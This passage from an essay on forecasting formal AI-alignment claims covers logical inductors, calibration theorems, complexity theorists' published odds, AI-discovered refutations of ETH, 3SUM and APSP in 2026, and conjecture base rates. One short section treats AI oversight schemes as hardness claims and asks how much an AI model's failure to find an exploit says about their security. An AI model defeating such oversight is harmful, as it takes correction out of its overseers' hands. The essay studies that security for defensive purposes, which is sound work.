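In that case, Pₙ(φₙ) → p. If no efficient rule can select places in π where 7s are unusually common or rare, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents. Nobody has proved that the digits of π are this unpredictable, although they appear to be. People making heuristic arguments use the overall frequency until someone finds a pattern, and the theorem makes this habit precise. Only patterns that an efficient trader can use will move the price.

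### Calibration and the need for feedback

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove three theorems about calibration. Each concerns the price of the nth sentence on day n, and applies only if the sentences are decidable and an efficient program can list them.

The first is recurring calibration. It concerns sentences with prices between two fractions a and b, such as 0.79 and 0.81. Sentences with prices just inside the edges count only in part. If the total count is infinite, the share of these sentences that are true, counted in the same way, comes arbitrarily close to the range from a to b again and again. If the share converges, its limit is in that range.

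The share may fail to converge, however. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each cluster are all true if a certain very late digit of π is even, and all false otherwise, so 50 cents is a sensible price for each one. But the latest complete cluster always contains about 90% of all the sentences so far. When its sentences are true, at least 90% of the sentences priced at 50 cents are true, and when they are false, at most about 10% are. The forecaster looks well calibrated only briefly, as the share moves between these levels. Claims about debate that all depend on whether factoring is hard would form such a cluster.

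Calibration alone proves little, as the forecaster who always said 50% showed. The second theorem, recurring unbiasedness, asks for more. For every weighting of the kind defined above, consider the average error:

Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ(φᵢ) − Tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

The weighted average error comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0. Suppose true and false claims alternate and every price is 50 cents. A weighting that selects every second claim then gives an average error of 50 cents, which is an error a logical inductor cannot keep making.

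The third theorem, unbiasedness from feedback, removes the words "if it converges". The average error tends to 0, even for clusters, provided that:

- the sentences are decidable, and an efficient program can list them;
- the weights have an infinite total, and an efficient program can write down a continuous rule that gives each one from the prices so far;
- the weights are zero except on a schedule of days f(1) < f(2) < f(3) and so on, where f(n) is greater than n and takes time polynomial in f(n) to compute;
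- computing whether the sentence for day f(n) is true takes time at most proportional to f(n + 1), the number of the next day on the schedule.

The last condition requires feedback, which lets a trader who bets against a bias learn the outcome of each bet before placing the next, as the careful seller of shares in digits of π does. The trader's possible losses then stay bounded, so it could exploit any lasting bias. Without feedback, unresolved bets accumulate, and in some plausible world the trader loses all of them.

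The gaps in the schedule can be enormous. Suppose deciding the sentence for day m takes 2^m steps, as it might if it required searching every line of play in a debate. Ignoring constant factors, a schedule that starts on day 2 can continue on days 4, 16 and 65,536. The next day would be 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. The theorem still holds because the schedule never ends, but it covers only four forecasts in the first 65,536 days. Like Foster and Hart's correction method, the theorem therefore helps little with alignment claims that may stay open for decades.

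### What the guarantees leave out

The theorems do not constrain any finite set of forecasts. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after someone changes its prices on finitely many days, for example by setting every price on day 23 to 0. A forecaster could therefore assign absurd probabilities to every alignment claim written down this century without violating the criterion, as long as the forecasts eventually improved.

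It is also impossible to compute, in general, how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin and return a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem by searching in parallel for a proof of φ and for a margin and a day, later than the one the program returns for that margin, on which the price of φ is more than that margin below $1. One of these searches must succeed, because the limiting price of a sentence with no proof is below $1. But no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, so the supposed program cannot exist.

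The published algorithm is far too slow to run. If it priced only 100 sentences, in whole cents, its brute-force search would have about 10^200 possible price lists to go through on a single day. It also can't concentrate on one particular conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend it for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of predicting data. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, but its basic idea of weighting many experts by their accuracy and simplicity is common in practical machine learning.

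In their 2016 work on optimal polynomial-time estimators, Kosoy and Appel instead start with a probability distribution over questions and look for a fast estimator whose average squared error no other fast estimator can noticeably improve on. This is closer to how one would score a forecaster on a set of conjectures, but someone still has to choose the distribution. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), study decisions rather than probabilities. Their ideal agent faces an endless series of choices, keeps testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about which options give high rewards, and follows the hypotheses whose predicted rewards are borne out. The guarantee for this agent also concerns its long-run behavior.

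None of the three calibration theorems covers sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. The prices of these sentences converge to values strictly between 0 and 1, and how far those values must stay from 0 and 1 depends on the sentence's complexity. The prices can never be scored, because there is no proof or disproof to score them against. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture may be such a sentence. A logical inductor's price for it would still not be arbitrary, because it would have to fit with the prices of related sentences.

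### Learning a general claim from its cases

Logicians classify claims by the "for every" and "there is" phrases that precede a condition a program can check. A Π1 claim has the form "for every x, the condition holds". Goldbach's conjecture is an example, because a program can check any given even number. A Π2 claim has the form "for every x there is a y such that the condition holds". An example is the twin prime conjecture, that for every number x there is a larger number y such that y and y + 2 are both prime.

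In 1964, the logician Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner's probability for a true Π1 claim should approach 1 as the reasoner sees more of its cases, with every case eventually included. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues described a probability assignment that meets this requirement and others, but no program can approximate it.

Will Sawin and Demski found a deeper obstacle in July 2013, a theorem summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2014). If a computable method of assigning probabilities converges to 1 on every true Π1 claim and has some plausible coherence properties, it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π2 claims.

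A sentence about its own probability shows how this can happen. Let S be the sentence "for every day there is a later day on which the probability of S is below 1%". This is a Π2 claim, because a program can compute the probability of S on any given day. Suppose S is false. Then the probability of S stays at or above 1% after some day. This is a true Π1 claim, so its probability approaches 1. But it implies that S is false, so a coherent reasoner's probability for S must approach 0, which is a contradiction. S is therefore true, so its probability falls below 1% infinitely often. If the probability converges, its limit is at most 1%, so the reasoner ends up at least 99% sure that S is false, even though S is true.

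Logical inductors avoid this problem because they do not meet Gaifman's requirement. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but has no proof in Peano arithmetic, its price will converge to a value below $1, however many even numbers the theorem prover checks. This seems acceptable, since never becoming quite certain of a true claim is a smaller mistake than becoming nearly certain of a false one.

In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) study a formal version of Gaifman's requirement, under which the probability that some number has a property must equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one number up to n has it. They show that a reasoner who follows this rule, obeys the axioms of probability and is certain of everything that Peano arithmetic proves must give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one.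 No formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment, so no program can compute it.

Without the rule, a program can approach some coherent assignments in the limit, but it still cannot compute any. At any finite stage, nobody can be sure how close the current value is to the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues contrast this with large-sample statistics, where researchers often know how quickly an estimate improves, and conclude that probabilities computable only in the limit are useless to finite reasoners. This criticism also applies to the limiting prices of a logical inductor. The theorems about the price of the nth sentence on day n are a partial answer, since those prices are computable, but these theorems don't give a useful rate of convergence either.

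### The logical form of alignment claims

Alignment claims come in several of these forms, and a claim's form determines what evidence can settle it. A Σ2 claim has the form "there is an x such that for every y, the condition holds", which reverses the order of "for every" and "there is" in a Π2 claim.

| Form | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | A given honest strategy wins a given debate on every 30-bit input | A long enough calculation |
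| Π1 | The same strategy wins on every input of any length | A single loss refutes it, but only a proof can confirm it |
| Π2 | No fast method can factor every large number | Only a proof, whether it is true or false |
| Σ2 | Some fast Bob always wins the debate about primes | Only a proof, whether it is true or false |

ARC's conjecture is also Σ2, since it asserts that some verifier works for every circuit. Individual cases are weak evidence about Σ2 and Π2 claims. If a factoring program fails on some number, that rules out only that program and leaves infinitely many others. Evidence about such claims has to come from other sources, as it does for the hardness of factoring.

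The calibration theorems apply best to finite claims, because these are always decidable. A researcher could fix a protocol, ask whether honest play wins at each input size, and get feedback from the small sizes. But small cases can mislead, as when tables of primes wrongly suggested that li(x) always exceeds the number of primes up to x.

Sawin and Demski's theorem shows that some true Π2 claims would receive low probabilities, but the sentence S was built to defeat one particular reasoner. The theorem gives no reason to think that a forecaster will be wrong about factoring or any other ordinary hardness hypothesis. It shows that success on Π1 claims need not carry over to Π2 claims, even for an ideal reasoner with unlimited time, so anyone who tests a predictor on mathematical conjectures should score the two kinds separately.

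## Complexity theorists' stated odds and the refutations of autumn 2026

Complexity theorists are among the few mathematicians who have published numerical odds on hardness hypotheses. Their odds are the closest available substitute for a track record on formal alignment claims, because the theory of debate uses the same classes of problems and often the same assumptions. Nobody could score these odds for years, until AI models settled several of the claims in October and November 2026.

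### Fourteen numbers from 2018

Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, gave personal odds on fourteen open claims in *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* (2018). He warned that the numbers were not rigorous and that comparisons between them mattered more than their exact values. Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* reprints the whole list.

Some of the claims concern complexity classes other than P and NP. EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. NEXP contains those for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, and coNEXP contains those for which every "no" answer has such a proof. L contains the problems that need only logarithmic memory, and RL also allows coin flips.

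| Claim | Meaning | Williams's credence | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP^NP ≠ BPP | Exponential time with free answers to NP questions beats fast randomised algorithms | 99% | |
| NEXP ⊄ P/poly | Some problem in NEXP has no small circuits | 97% | |
| L ≠ NP | Some problem in NP needs more than logarithmic memory | 95% | |
| NP ⊄ SIZE(n^k) | For each fixed k, some problem in NP needs circuits of more than about n^k gates | 93% | |
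| BPP ⊆ SUBEXP | Deterministic algorithms can replace fast randomised ones in less than exponential time | 90% | |
| P ≠ PSPACE | Some problem that needs only polynomial memory takes more than polynomial time | 90% | |
| P ≠ NP | Some problem with quickly checkable solutions has no fast algorithm | 80% | |
| ETH | The logic puzzle 3-SAT takes exponential time | 70% | Refuted |
| NC1 ≠ TC0 | Circuits of logarithmic depth beat constant-depth circuits that take majority votes | 50% | |
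| NEXP ≠ EXP | The exponential-time version of P ≠ NP | 45% | |
| SETH | With longer clauses, such puzzles take close to 2^n steps | 25% | Refuted |
| NEXP ≠ coNEXP | In exponential time, some "no" answers lack the proofs that "yes" answers have | 20% | |
| NSETH | Even checking a proof that a puzzle has no solution takes close to 2^n steps | 15% | Refuted |
| L ≠ RL | Coin flips help a computer with logarithmic memory | 5% | Refuted |

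The listed credences are consistent with the rule that a claim cannot be more probable than its consequences. NSETH (15%) implies SETH (25%), which implies ETH (70%), which implies P ≠ NP (80%).

Williams explained the less popular numbers in *MIT Complexity Theorist*, an interview with Peterman from before the refutations. Williams first put the probability of P ≠ NP at about 75%, then raised it to 80% after Aaronson, a college classmate, complained. Williams's main reason for doubt is that researchers keep finding algorithms much faster than anyone expected, while proofs that a problem is hard usually confirm what everyone already believed. Williams trusts an intuition less after having to revise it many times.

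The 45% for NEXP ≠ EXP has a more specific basis. The question is equivalent to whether an algorithm can efficiently solve enormous logic puzzles that a tiny program can print in full. Such puzzles must be very regular, and Williams suspects that an algorithm might always be able to exploit the regularity.

Williams also gives an 80% chance that NEXP equals coNEXP, based on a counting argument. Suppose there are eight possible inputs of a certain length, and a trustworthy hint that exactly five of them have the answer "yes". Proving that five inputs have the answer "yes" then also proves that the other three have the answer "no". In exponential time, a computer can check proofs for all the "yes" inputs of a given length. It is still unknown whether such a computation could also produce the hint.

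### Is 20% far too high?

Lance Fortnow, who runs the blog Computational Complexity with fellow complexity theorist Bill Gasarch, objected in his post *NP is Hard* (2018) that a 20% chance of P = NP was "nearly 20% too high". He said that arguments from past surprises select a few famous results and ignore the many theorems that went as expected. He added that the major surprises came in the field's first two decades, with none on that scale since the early 1990s. He found the 80% chance of NEXP = coNEXP even harder to accept, because that equality would give every easily described tautology a short proof.

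Gasarch's polls of researchers show that Fortnow's side of this argument is the popular one.

| Answer | 2002 | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | 61% | 83% | 88% |
| P = NP | 9% | 9% | 12% |

The majority grew because fewer people were undecided or gave some other answer, while the share who answered P = NP did not fall. An 88% share of respondents does not imply a credence of 88%, because the poll would look the same whether each of them was 60% or 99% sure. They also all drew on much the same evidence.

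Suppose Fortnow's credence in P = NP is 1%. If P ≠ NP, the squared errors will be 0.04 for Williams and 0.0001 for Fortnow. If P = NP, they will be 0.64 and 0.98. Fortnow's forecast has the better expected score whenever the right credence is below 10.5%, the midpoint between his 1% and Williams's 20%. Nobody can score the forecasts yet, because P versus NP is still open. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026) reports that Fortnow's belief that P ≠ NP has not wavered and that he does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". A commenter replied that AI might soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months, so confidence about the timing amounts to confidence that people would fail for centuries.

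### One algorithm for 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n integers add up to 0. Trying every triple takes about n³ steps. A faster method sorts the list and then, for each number a, looks for two others that add up to −a. It starts with the smallest and largest numbers, moving up from the smaller one if their sum is too small and down from the larger one if it is too large. This takes about n steps for each a, or n² in total. The 3SUM hypothesis is that no algorithm solves the problem in time n^(2−ε) for any fixed ε above 0.

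All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network. The textbook algorithms take about n³ steps for n points, and the APSP hypothesis is that no algorithm takes time n^(3−ε) for any ε > 0.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses on 5 October, with running times of n^1.9992 for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the central algorithm, which the two researchers simplified and strengthened. The saving is tiny. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM method would halve the running time only once the list had about 10^376 numbers. It still counts as a refutation because the hypotheses ruled out any improvement in the exponent, however small.

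Both results come from an algorithm for a problem about overlapping sets. The input is two groups of N sets, all drawn from the same D elements, where D is at most N^(1/18), and a list of up to N²/√D pairs, each with one set from each group. The problem is to count the elements each pair has in common. Comparing the listed pairs one at a time takes D steps per pair, or up to N²√D in total. The complete table of N² answers is the product of two long, thin matrices, which fast matrix multiplication can compute in slightly more than N² steps. The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063. With D = 100, the three methods take about 10N², N² and 0.75N² steps, again ignoring constants.

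The new algorithm modifies Don Coppersmith's 1982 method for multiplying thin matrices. It performs only the operations that affect the entries on the list. With most matrix methods, this would not save enough computation. It does with Coppersmith's method because that method uses an identity, discovered by Arnold Schönhage, that has a sparse structure.

Researchers had already proved that a fast algorithm for the set problem would give fast algorithms for 3SUM and APSP. They did this to show that the set problem was hard. Once the set problem turned out to be easier than expected, the same proofs became recipes for solving the other two. At least ten hypotheses fell together:

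- the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses for whole numbers, and the versions for real numbers
- the hypothesis for shortest paths in directed networks without lengths
- the Exact Triangle hypothesis, about finding three linked points whose links have weights that add up to 0
- its extension to larger groups of points
- three "hinted" conjectures about multiplying a matrix by a series of vectors when partial information about the vectors arrives early.

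Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that many researchers had regarded a close relative of the set problem as one of the most reliably hard problems in the field. The evidence seemed good, because the problem had to be hard if either 3SUM or APSP was. Someone who gave 3SUM and APSP each a 90% chance of being hard, and treated the two hypotheses as independent, would have put the chance that the set problem was hard at 99% (1 − 0.1²) or higher. But the hypotheses were not independent, because a fast algorithm for the set problem would refute both.

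### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT puzzle consists of n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three variables to have a given value. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps. Each clause rules out one of the eight settings of its three variables, so an algorithm can try only the other seven and repeat this with the clauses that remain, which takes about 7^(n/3), or 1.91^n, steps. Cleverer methods reduce the base further. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi's Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), from 1999, is that for some ε above 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps, which means the base can't get arbitrarily close to 1. The strong version, SETH, is that for every ε above 0, there is a clause length k for which no algorithm solves the puzzle in 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

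OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026. An internal Claude model had found a similar algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). For any fixed clause length, the running time is

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

If we ignore constants and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent is about 0.13n when n is 2^10,000 and 0.02n when n is 2^1,000,000. It eventually falls below every fixed fraction of n, so both ETH and SETH are false.

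The algorithms count a puzzle's solutions, and a puzzle is solvable exactly when the count is not zero. The count is a sum with one term for every setting of the variables, and the terms can be regrouped. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) analyses Anthropic's method as a recursion that rewrites and merges parts of a sum. In the basic case, K nodes are all linked to one another, and the sum runs over the settings of S bits on those links. Adding up the terms directly takes about 2^S steps. No method of this type can do better than about 2^(S/log₂ K), so the possible savings grow slowly as the number of nodes increases. With 1,024 nodes, the exponent shrinks by at most a factor of ten.

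OpenAI's algorithm has no practical effect on solving puzzles. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is just an exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. Szeider also checked the formal statement OpenAI proved in Lean and found it faithful, although its bound is slightly weaker than the one above. Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams had agreed to study the proof with OpenAI.

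The refutation also disproves every claim that implies ETH. NSETH is one, because when a fast algorithm finds no solution, its run is a proof that there is none. The refutation does not disprove the consequences of ETH and SETH. For example, finding two perpendicular vectors in a list of n may still take about n² steps, as SETH implied, but this claim has lost its main support.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that an older, weaker hypothesis can replace ETH in many hardness proofs. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed this hypothesis in 1990. It holds that no algorithm solves logic puzzles of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above 0, and the new algorithms are far too slow to refute it. Researchers had used ETH to prove that hundreds of other problems are hard, and many of these results still hold under the older hypothesis with a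 slightly smaller exponent. For example, ETH implied that planning a round trip through all n points of a flat map takes at least 2^(c√n) steps for some constant c. The older hypothesis still rules out an algorithm that takes 2^(n^0.49) steps.

### Claims that proved true

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, turned out as they had predicted. It concerns polynomials of degree d in n bits whose values always lie between 0 and 1. It states that if such a polynomial varies by more than a fixed amount over random inputs, then changing some single bit must affect it by at least 1 over a polynomial in d, however large n is.

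Two examples show why both conditions matter. The average of n bits has degree 1 and depends little on any one bit, but for large n it hardly varies, because it is nearly always close to 1/2. A majority vote also depends little on any one bit and varies a great deal, but its degree as a polynomial grows with n.

If the conjecture is true, quantum computers have no enormous advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data. When a quantum algorithm looks up T bits of its input, its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. An ordinary algorithm can read the most influential bit, substitute its value into the polynomial, and repeat until the polynomial is almost constant. If there is always an influential bit to read, as the conjecture claims, this takes a number of steps polynomial in T and works for most inputs.

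In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof, produced by an internal Claude model, that some bit has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Lean verified the proof and that specialists soon wrote their own explanation. Aaronson counts the result as a successful prediction but gives no probability for it, so the prediction has no Brier score.

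Aaronson had been surprised that the conjecture was not among the 372 solved problems in OpenAI's 6 October release. Its absence was almost no evidence that it was false, because OpenAI's model had solved about a tenth of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. If the model proves 10% of true claims and refutes 10% of false ones, its failure to settle a claim doesn't change the probability that the claim is true.

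The release did include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns systems of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns modulo a large number. The conjecture is that finding an assignment that satisfies 1% of the equations is NP-hard, even if some assignment satisfies 99% of them. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, never doubted that it was true, but many colleagues did (Aaronson, 2026, *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*). Moshkovitz says the main innovation is a new error-correcting code with a test that tolerates noise.

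Gasarch correctly predicted that the same conjecture would be proved, but was not always right about when. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, lists a 2006 prediction of a proof by 2011, a 2016 prediction of a proof by 2026, and a January 2026 prediction of a proof by 2046. The last two were correct, but in January Gasarch expected a wait of ten to twenty years. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), has given up predicting what AI will prove next.

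A lower bound on matrix multiplication is an exception to Williams's rule that lower bounds rarely surprise. In October, OpenAI's model showed that two n × n matrices can be multiplied in about n^2.25 steps, down from n^2.371. Many researchers had expected the exponent to fall eventually to 2. In November, another OpenAI proof showed that 2.25 is optimal for algorithms built from ordinary arithmetic operations. Gasarch had never considered that someone might prove this (*Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*, Computational Complexity, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, which was the expected answer.

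### Scoring Williams's odds

Two results in October refuted four of Williams's fourteen claims. The algorithm for logic puzzles refuted ETH, SETH and NSETH. A proof in OpenAI's release refuted L ≠ RL. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes that proof as a full derandomisation of logarithmic memory.

The squared errors are 0.49, 0.0625, 0.0225 and 0.0025, which average to a Brier score of 0.144, better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. ETH accounts for 85% of the total error. Williams gained most from doubting SETH, which was a minority view. A forecaster who gave SETH 75% would have a squared error of 0.56 on it. Because all four claims were false, AUROC is undefined, and the sample cannot show whether Williams ranks true claims above false ones.

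Williams gave P ≠ NP a probability of 80% and ETH 70%. Since ETH implies P ≠ NP, that left 10% for ETH failing while P ≠ NP, and 20% for P = NP. Learning only that ETH was false should therefore have lowered Williams's credence in P ≠ NP to 10/30, or about 33%.

Few complexity theorists would accept that figure. Besides showing that ETH is false, the refutation gave an algorithm that is only slightly faster than exponential and far from polynomial. But this extra information justifies 80% only if such a narrow failure was much more likely if P ≠ NP than if P = NP. A simpler explanation is that 10 percentage points was too little probability for a narrow failure. Checking conditional probabilities like this one could have exposed the problem in 2018, without any new theorem.

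Another difficulty is that hardness hypotheses are easier to refute than to prove, because a refutation needs only one algorithm, while a proof has to exclude every possible algorithm. Suppose 80 of 100 such hypotheses are true, and over a decade researchers refute 10 of the 20 false ones but prove only 2 of the 80 true ones. Only 2 of the 12 settled hypotheses, or 17%, are then true, so a forecaster who correctly gave every hypothesis 80% would look badly overconfident. Williams's four settled claims probably have the same bias.

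### How many tests were there?

Counting each refuted hypothesis separately greatly exaggerates how much was learned that autumn. The 3SUM breakthrough refuted ten hypotheses, and the ETH breakthrough refuted at least five: ETH itself, SETH, NSETH, a version about counting solutions, and a hypothesis about satisfying as many clauses as possible. AI models proved the Unique Games Conjecture, the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and VP ≠ VNP. With 15 claims refuted and three proved, 3 of 18 claims (17%) were true, but 3 of the 5 breakthroughs (60%) were proofs.

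People notice the results that somebody managed to prove, so neither percentage estimates how often such conjectures are true. The two differ only because of how many names researchers had given to closely related claims. The difference could have gone the other way, since the Unique Games Conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately, and counting each of those separately would raise the share of true claims.

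Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If every two of k claims have correlation r, their average is as informative as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent claims. With r = 0.5, ten claims are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.98. However many claims one adds, the total never reaches 2. When claims stand or fall together, r is 1, and they count as a single test.

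Someone scoring a forecaster should therefore group claims by the discovery that would settle them, though the groups may be visible only afterwards. The proofs linking 3SUM and APSP to the set problem were public long before October 2026, so a careful scorer could have grouped those claims in advance. No known reduction linked them to ETH, which a separate algorithm settled. But both algorithms came from new AI models within the same month, so the dates of the two discoveries had a common cause.

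### What the old reasons were worth

Gasarch wrote down reasons for believing the 3SUM, APSP and Exponential Time hypotheses about two years before they were refuted, and later published those reasons unchanged in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The main reason was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed. Gasarch thought the case for P ≠ NP was better, because a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for everything in NP, and regretted that the other three hypotheses had no comparable support. Only 15 to 20 problems were known to be equivalent to 3SUM, and a similar number to APSP.

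The result was "1-for-4" including the Unique Games Conjecture, which Gasarch had also believed. A fairer count is 1-for-3, because the same algorithm refuted both the 3SUM and APSP conjectures. The notes correctly identified the weak point, and the only claim nobody has refuted is the one with the strongest support. Gasarch now suggests replacements, such as the conjecture that no algorithm solves 3SUM faster than n^1.5, "at least until AI gives" one.

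Vassilevska Williams's account shows that the decades of failure may have meant little. After other researchers posed the hinted conjectures in 2019, she was convinced they were false and told students about a simple approach that should refute them. It failed with the best-known matrix identities. A doctoral student, Shyan Akmal, tried a few more and wrote up the attempts in March 2023, but the notes then lay untouched. Claude's refutation used the same approach with the identity in Coppersmith's 1982 paper.

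To see how close the field had been to a refutation, Vassilevska Williams gave Akmal's notes, Coppersmith's paper and the conjectures to two publicly available Claude models with no internet access. Both refuted the conjectures in under half an hour. A second prompt led both to the algorithm that, by known reductions, also refutes the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. Without the notes, neither model succeeded in three attempts, and one concluded that this route probably would not lead to a refutation.

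Many people had worked on 3SUM, but person-years are a poor measure of how many promising approaches they had exhausted. A survey of opinions about 3SUM would have missed one specialist's well-founded doubt about a neighbouring conjecture. Opinions can also reflect what is useful to believe. Williams told Peterman that treating SETH as false was productive even if it was true, because failed attempts to refute it led to other algorithms. Impagliazzo stressed that he and Paturi had deliberately called SETH a hypothesis rather than a conjecture. A forecaster should ask experts for their odds and reasons separately from their working assumptions.

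### Schemes that no strategy can exploit

An alignment researcher might conjecture that no efficient strategy can exploit a certain oversight scheme, meaning that every efficient strategy fails to fool the judge in at least one case. A hardness hypothesis is similarly the claim that every fast algorithm fails on at least one input, so a single efficient program that never fails is enough to refute either kind of claim.

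A guarantee that an attacker needs 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε could fail, as ETH did, even if an attack remains impossible for any input that fits in a computer. A researcher who needs only the weaker guarantee, that attacks on such inputs are impossible, should state that one and give it a higher probability.

When an AI model finds no exploit, as when a prover finds no proof, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed. If the model would find an existing exploit 10% of the time, its failure raises an 80% credence that the scheme is secure to only 82%, whereas a 90% detection rate would raise it to 98%. Developers could estimate that rate by testing the model on schemes with known flaws. They would also have to vary the hints, since a few pages of old notes made the difference between failure and success on the hinted conjectures.

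## Published conjectures: how long they last and how often they are false

Williams gave odds on fourteen claims that specialists had discussed for years. A new formal claim about an alignment scheme lacks that history and is more like the conjectures mathematicians put at the end of ordinary research papers, so a forecaster could start from the share of those that turn out to be false.

### Two hundred conjectures from recent papers

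Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, describe OpenConjecture, a dataset of conjectures from mathematics papers that appeared from February 2026 onwards. They used language models to keep only the conjectures that a paper's authors pose as unsolved, which left 1,924 in the June version. They drew 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures would not dominate the sample.

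Three OpenAI models tried in turn to settle the conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol received the full paper, could search the web, and had to answer with a proof, a counterexample or "unresolved". GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried the conjectures that Sol left unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that still remained. The two later models received the earlier attempts but could not search the web. The median cost per attempt ranged from $0.41 to $1.71, depending on the model.

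| Model | Conjectures tried | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 92 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 75 |
| All three | 200 | 70 | 55 | 75 |

If every proposal is right, 70 conjectures are false, 55 are true, and the other 75 could be either. Between 35% (70 of 200) and 72.5% (145 of 200) of the conjectures are then false.

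Some of the proposals are probably wrong. Jenne and colleagues gave each one to a new instance of the model that had produced it, and 84% passed this review, so about 20 of the 125 failed. A faulty proof doesn't show that a conjecture is false, and a faulty counterexample doesn't show that it is true, so these 20 conjectures go back to being unresolved. The effect on the bounds depends on which proposals failed:

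- If counterexamples and proofs failed at the same rate, 59 counterexamples and 46 proofs remain, and between 29.5% and 77% of the conjectures are false.
- If all 20 failures were counterexamples, the range is 25% to 72.5%.
- If all 20 were proofs, it is 35% to 82.5%.

No expert checked any of the proposals. A model reviewing another instance's work may also miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, so even these ranges are uncertain. Jenne and colleagues warn against treating their counts as rates of newly solved problems.

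The results for each model are weak evidence about how many of the 75 remaining conjectures are false. Counterexamples made up 60% of the resolutions GPT-5.6 Sol proposed, 58% for Sol Pro, and 35% for Astra Pro. Astra Pro worked on the conjectures that the other two had not resolved. If 35% of the last 75 are also false, the total is 96 of 200, or 48%. But Astra Pro proposed only 17 resolutions, so the 95% confidence interval for its share runs from about 14% to 62%, which would put the total between 40% and 58%. The share may also be different for the last 75, since none of the three models resolved them.

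Published mathematical work done with AI contains more proofs than refutations. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, searched 32,944 papers from March to August 2026 for disclosed use of AI. The papers in which AI made a substantive contribution covered 717 named open problems. A language model used the papers' own descriptions of their results to label 329 of these problems as resolved true and 181 as resolved false. By these labels, 35% of the resolved problems were false, compared with 56% in OpenConjecture.

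The two samples differ in ways that could explain this. Researchers in the second sample chose their problems and mostly published their successes. A named problem has usually survived the obvious tests, whereas a conjecture in a new paper may be one that nobody has seriously attempted, as Jenne and colleagues note. A claim that an alignment researcher wrote down last week is more like the new conjectures. The evidence supports a starting credence of roughly 50% that it is true as written, even if the researcher is confident.

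Jenne and colleagues also looked for signs of which conjectures the models would settle. A model had scored beforehand how likely each conjecture was to be solved in the near term. The average score was 0.34 for conjectures that were later proved and 0.26 for those that stayed unresolved, with a lot of overlap. The unresolved attempts often read as if the answer was close, and those by Astra Pro typically included eight smaller results with proofs. But neither the length of an attempt nor the number of results in it predicted whether the next model would succeed. A failed proof that looks nearly finished is therefore little reason for a forecaster to raise a credence.

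### Misstated conjectures

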